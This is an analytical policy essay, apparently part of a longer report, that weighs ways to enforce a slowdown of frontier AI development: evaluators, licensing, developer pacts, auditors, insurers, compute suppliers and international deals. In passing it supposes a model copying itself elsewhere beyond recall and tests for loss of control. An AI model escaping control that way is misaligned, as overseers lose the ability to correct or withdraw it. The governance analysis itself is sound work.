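Any leading developer can say that stopping alone would be pointless, and can be right as long as the others say the same. Gizmodo complained that calls for coordinated slowing let companies look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. Karnofsky's reply to this kind of objection is that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk model if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. But whether a slowdown looks possible depends partly on what Anthropic and its rivals are willing to do first.

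Dearnaley uses a rough calculation to argue that a careful company should keep working toward advanced AI. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company gets there first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 67%. That falls to 60% if the company stops for good.

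A company that pauses might also persuade the whole field to slow down. If a field-wide slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, stopping permanently is worthwhile only if it has at least a 22% chance of persuading everyone. Few people would put the chance that high. But a short pause that lowers the company's chance of being first from 33% to 30% needs only about a 3% chance of persuading the others. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a strong argument against stopping permanently may be much weaker when applied to a pause of a few weeks.

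The calculation also depends on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. If all developers are equally careful, one company stopping doesn't reduce safety, and even a tiny chance of persuading the others is enough to justify it. People who work at a company tend to trust its judgment, and can easily put its chance of a safe outcome at 80% and everyone else's at 60%. If three rivals all did this, they would all keep going, even though at most one of them can be the most careful.

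## Proposals that would create an enforcer

A developer that won't stop alone may still accept an authority that can stop every developer at once. Since July 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and many of their employees have called for common limits on AI development, though they disagree about how much enforcement power anyone should have.

The five tests of an enforcer (rule, evidence, judgment, consequence and independence) also apply to these proposals. A sixth question is whether a proposal binds developers that did not volunteer. A proposal that binds only volunteers could pass all five tests and still leave the least careful developer free to deploy first.

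### The staff statement

The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

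The signers did not say who would judge whether AI was advancing too fast, or who could order anyone to stop. That probably made the letter easier for employees of rival companies to sign. Their personal comments differ. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants developers to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the effort can work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

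In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complains that when people call for pacing, "no one knows what that means." He expects governments to try it anyway once the speed of progress frightens them, and to use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes a more specific plan. Developers would first admit outside evaluators, then agree on safety standards and limits with other companies in democratic countries, and finally seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

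The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and its finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. OpenAI's protocols for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

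Embedded evaluators are most useful for gathering evidence. Because they work in the building, they can ask engineers about problems that never reached a formal report. But they can't order a halt, and the company that invited them can ask them to leave.

Amodei compares evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and thinks an evaluator earning a fifth of what the people at neighboring desks earn will eventually apply for a job like theirs. A cooling-off period before evaluators could take such jobs would help, because it would delay the reward for being agreeable, but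 it would not stop good evaluators from leaving for better-paid work elsewhere.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In November, Amodei went much further and proposed legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his reason, that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His outline has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
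- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help improve later models until a waiting period had passed, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

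The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For the fifth part, Amodei prefers that an agency stop models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) calls the combination close to "a license to train", because the agency could act even if no harm was imminent.

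On paper, this comes closer to passing all five tests than any other company proposal, and it would bind developers that never volunteered. Its weak point is that if a developer can choose among several licensed testers, each has a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies did before 2008. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had the same weakness when it recommended in June that developers "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". Licensing would let the government remove a bad tester, but only a rule about who assigns testers would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

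A legislature would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose it drew the line at 10% on some agreed scale. A developer could then train five models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and never have to wait. The fifth would be about 54% better than the starting model (1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54). To close this loophole, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

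Embedded evaluators would be important for the waiting period, because outsiders cannot see which model a company's researchers are using. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the period substantially, which is sensible because nobody yet knows whether 60 days is enough time to find a serious flaw.

### Thresholds or limits on computing

Amodei also considered limiting how much computing power a company may spend on making its models more capable. He came to prefer thresholds because they reward a company for making models safer, while a limit on computing power only slows the company down. Lifland favors the limit.

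A limit on computation looks easier to enforce than a capability threshold. An inspector can check the limit by counting chips and the hours they run. To enforce the threshold, the inspector has to decide whether a model's safeguards have kept up with its abilities, which is a hard scientific question. The developer also knows far more about the model than the agency does, and can usually make a plausible argument that it is safe enough.

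Enforcing a limit would still take some judgment, because someone has to classify each experiment as capability or safety research, and many are both. In the autumn, METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. An agency would need the power to require such a check.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI proposed its own plan for legislation in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan was most developed on preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law, and much vaguer about how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds and which institutions would do the assessing. If Congress passed only the preemption part, states would lose their power to enforce before any other body had gained it.

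On September 21, OpenAI published a second proposal, for international technical standards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would lead the work with national industry bodies and similar institutes abroad. The standards could cover how to measure the automation of AI research, when a human must review automated research, and how to classify and report incidents.

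OpenAI wrote that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law, so nobody would judge a company or order it to stop unless a government chose to. OpenAI cited aviation as a precedent for countries sharing technical standards without giving up national authority. National aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but OpenAI did not ask governments to create the same power over AI.

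The third proposal came on November 30, hours after Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

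They did suggest a measure, perplexity. To calculate it, a tester gives a model a text and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each actual next word. Over *N* words, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*). A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better model would score lower.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would give developers a common number that their frameworks lack. But the score depends on the text, so an outsider would have to keep a text that no developer had trained on and test everyone's models on it. A company could also stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

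The table applies the six questions to these proposals. It leaves out the staff statement, which does not describe an enforcer.

| Proposal | Rule the company cannot rewrite | Evidence it does not select | Judgment it does not make | Consequence it cannot refuse | Judge it cannot choose or dismiss | Binds non-volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | No | Largely | An opinion only | No | No | No |
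| Amodei's outline for a law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for an agency, uncertain for licensed testers | Yes, within the country |
| OpenAI's technical standards | Only if a government adopts them | Only through incident reports and common measurements | Not proposed | Not proposed | Not proposed | Only if a government adopts them |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Possibly, if developers set them jointly | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |

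### Agreements among developers

Developers could also bind one another by contract, without waiting for a law. Unlike a voluntary framework, a contract would let each company sue the others for breaking it.

A binding pact would need a rule that everyone measures the same way and inspectors with equal access to every member. It would also need an arbitrator whom no single member could remove, and a penalty that did not depend on the offender's cooperation. Each company could, for instance, leave a large deposit with a bank, and the arbitrator could order the bank to pay it to the other members after a breach. The deposit would have to exceed what a company gains by deploying early by enough to offset the chance that a breach goes unpunished. Members would have to give long notice before leaving, or a company could avoid the penalty by resigning just before a profitable launch.

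Such a pact might pass most of the five tests for its members. They could still rewrite it together, which is a danger if they are all impatient to release something. It would fail the sixth test, because a company that expects to profit from being less careful has no reason to sign.

American competition law is a further obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back products looks much like a cartel limiting supply. Violations can be crimes, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

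Good intentions are not a reliable defense under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers that agreed to delay their models would risk making a similar claim. Sharing safety research or using the same tests carries less legal risk, since each developer still decides when to launch.

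Congress could remove the risk by passing an exemption, and a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would create one for coordination among AI developers on safety. An exemption for sharing information about dangers would add little to what lawyers may already allow. An exemption for joint limits on training would make a real slowdown possible, but it could also shelter an agreement to keep out a new rival. Either exemption would only permit a pact, without requiring anyone to join or punishing members that leave.

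Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He was right about much of what a company can do, including admitting evaluators, sharing research and delaying its own models. But he left open whether OpenAI could lawfully agree with Anthropic and Google on how fast all three will go. A company would need such an agreement if it was holding back only because it expected its rivals to do the same. The White House accord that companies signed in September does not obviously solve this, because officials cannot waive the antitrust laws just by encouraging companies to cooperate.

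### Auditors, insurers and suppliers

Private organizations can enforce rules too, if a company cannot operate without their consent. Publicly traded American companies must file audited accounts, for example, so an auditor that refuses to sign can cause them serious trouble. A law could similarly bar developers from releasing a model until an auditor approves its safeguards. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the idea.

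Karpf fears that private monitors would repeat the history of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. Andersen had a legal role and trained staff, but it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

A government could assign and pay AI auditors, rather than leaving developers to hire their own. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this could make audits more truthful. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those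 auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but auditors hired by the companies they audit have the same conflict of interest in both cases.

Insurers have a financial reason to look for danger, as they do in the nuclear industry. But an insurer could stop a developer only if the law required insurance, since the developer could otherwise go without it. Insurers also care only about losses they might have to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has to carry $1 billion of insurance. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It would want some safeguards but would have little reason to demand expensive ones against the largest disasters.

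Suppliers of computing power could act faster than either, since a developer that rents its computers cannot train without them. But cloud companies earn money from that training, and several of the largest have invested in developers or build their own models. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so no outside cloud provider could stop it by refusing service.

In June 2026, a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, helped set off a government crackdown on Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and is also an investor in the company. The US Department of Commerce then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles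 after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

The US government can therefore already force a leading model off the market, at least for a time, through powers that Congress did not design for AI safety. Amazon did not have to judge Anthropic or cut off its computing power. This limited role may be the most realistic one for a supplier, which can see some things a regulator cannot but has too many interests of its own to be the judge.

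| Private arrangement | Rule the company cannot rewrite | Evidence it does not select | Judgment it does not make | Consequence it cannot refuse | Judge it cannot choose or dismiss | Binds non-volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pact | Only with the other members' consent | Yes, with shared inspectors | Yes, with an arbitrator | Yes, with a deposit | Members choose together | No |
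| Auditor whose approval the law requires | Yes | Yes, with full access | Yes | Yes | Only if a regulator assigns the auditor | Yes |
| Insurer, if the law requires cover | Partly, since it can negotiate terms | Yes, if the insurer inspects | Yes | Yes | No, it can change insurers | Yes |
| Supplier of computing power | Partly, since it can negotiate terms | Only what the supplier can see | Yes | Only if the company rents its computers | No, if another supplier has capacity | Only the supplier's customers |

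### Developers outside American law

An American agency could stop a training run in California but not one in China. It might keep a Chinese company from selling a model in the United States, but it could not recall weights the company had already published.

Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by stopping shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking Chinese access to data centers abroad, protecting American models from theft, and cracking down on distillation. American developers could then use some of their lead to be more careful.

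*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with domestic rules and extending them internationally. It argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

The time this gains depends on how much the followers rely on the leaders. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and American ones stop completely, the Chinese catch up in nine months at their old speed. If losing access to new American models halves that speed, they need 18 months. A slowdown among the followers helps, but no plausible slowdown would extend a lead of months to a decade.

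Amodei seems to think careful domestic rules could provide much of the extra year or two he wants. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so domestic rules alone probably can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. The two agree on most of what a first American law should contain. They disagree mainly about the unsettled question of how hard it will be to make very advanced AI safe.

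In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Those treaties worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can find a data center, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model, so inspectors would probably need access to the sites. The two countries have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that Amodei welcomed in November.

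On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, an advantage over any agreement among companies or democracies. But it works by consensus and has no power to punish members that break their commitments. The compact would create an enforcer only if governments wrote its principles into their own laws, and Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

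Open-weight models are a problem for American law too. In July, Nvidia organized a letter against limits on them, which OpenAI and Google signed after initially holding back. Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Any rule that requires developers to keep control of a model does prohibit publishing its weights, because they can no longer monitor its use or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it. An agency could limit the damage by applying the rule only above a high capability threshold. Most open-weight models would then remain legal, but the strongest ones would reach the threshold some months after the closed models did.

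### Capture and self-interest

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can gain from strict rules if the rules hurt their competitors more, and Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require. Karpf, whose politics are very different from Sacks's, shares this suspicion. He believes Amodei is sincere but objects that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise its promises when they become inconvenient.

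The November plan counts against the strongest version of this charge. The agency could block Anthropic's own training runs, and Anthropic would be among the first companies subject to that power because its models are among the most capable. A company seeking protection would also normally want federal law to override state law and shield it from lawsuits. But Amodei, quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and writes that complying with it should not protect a company from liability.

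Anthropic and OpenAI could still capture the regulator later by shaping the thresholds, supplying most of the experts, or helping decide who gets a license to test. That risk is a good reason for legislators to write those parts of the law themselves, but a weaker reason to have no law. If legislators fully accepted Sacks's argument, each company would continue to write its own rules.

Karpf mainly objects to the industry designing its own supervision at all. He cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm without any new law. But the commission mostly acts after a company has done something wrong, and a case can take years, so it would not fill the same role as an agency that can stop a training run. Karpf's September claim that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate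 itself is also out of date, because Amodei wrote in November that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

### A bad regulator

Officials can also make mistakes or use their power for other purposes. Critics can cite the June order as a recent example. A group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it, warning that it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The models were useful for finding software flaws, and the order took them away from people who protect software from attack.

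Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. In practice, the agency would probably have to state its reasons, meet a deadline and defend its decision in court. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor. He still supports the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own.

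I think Lifland has the stronger argument. An agency that wrongly blocks a safe model causes a delay, which can be damaging, and even dangerous if defenders need the model. But the agency can reverse that decision, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public or it has copied itself elsewhere. This does depend on the agency admitting its errors quickly, and not every agency does.

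Staffing may be the harder problem. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the public needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". A government agency would have as much trouble as METR matching the industry's salaries. It could borrow experts from companies, but that would bring back the risk of capture.

### Smaller developers

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. If an audit, a security program and a team of evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 20% and might give up.

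Both leading companies say they want to avoid this. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for young companies that are not at the frontier, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls for minimal extra burdens on most developers and open-source models. Legislators can write this into law by setting a minimum for revenue or computing power, as California did.

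A revenue minimum would exempt small companies, but a small company might train a dangerous model, and more of them will be able to if training gets cheaper. An agency could instead apply the rules to every model above a capability threshold and either charge small developers less for the tests or pay for the tests itself. Small developers would still have to wait for approval.

### Who might pass such a law

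Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass, and an override requires two-thirds of each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

The president cannot veto state laws, and Amodei also intends his principles for states and other countries. New York's legislature has already voted for a similar ban on unreasonably risky models, which the governor later had removed.
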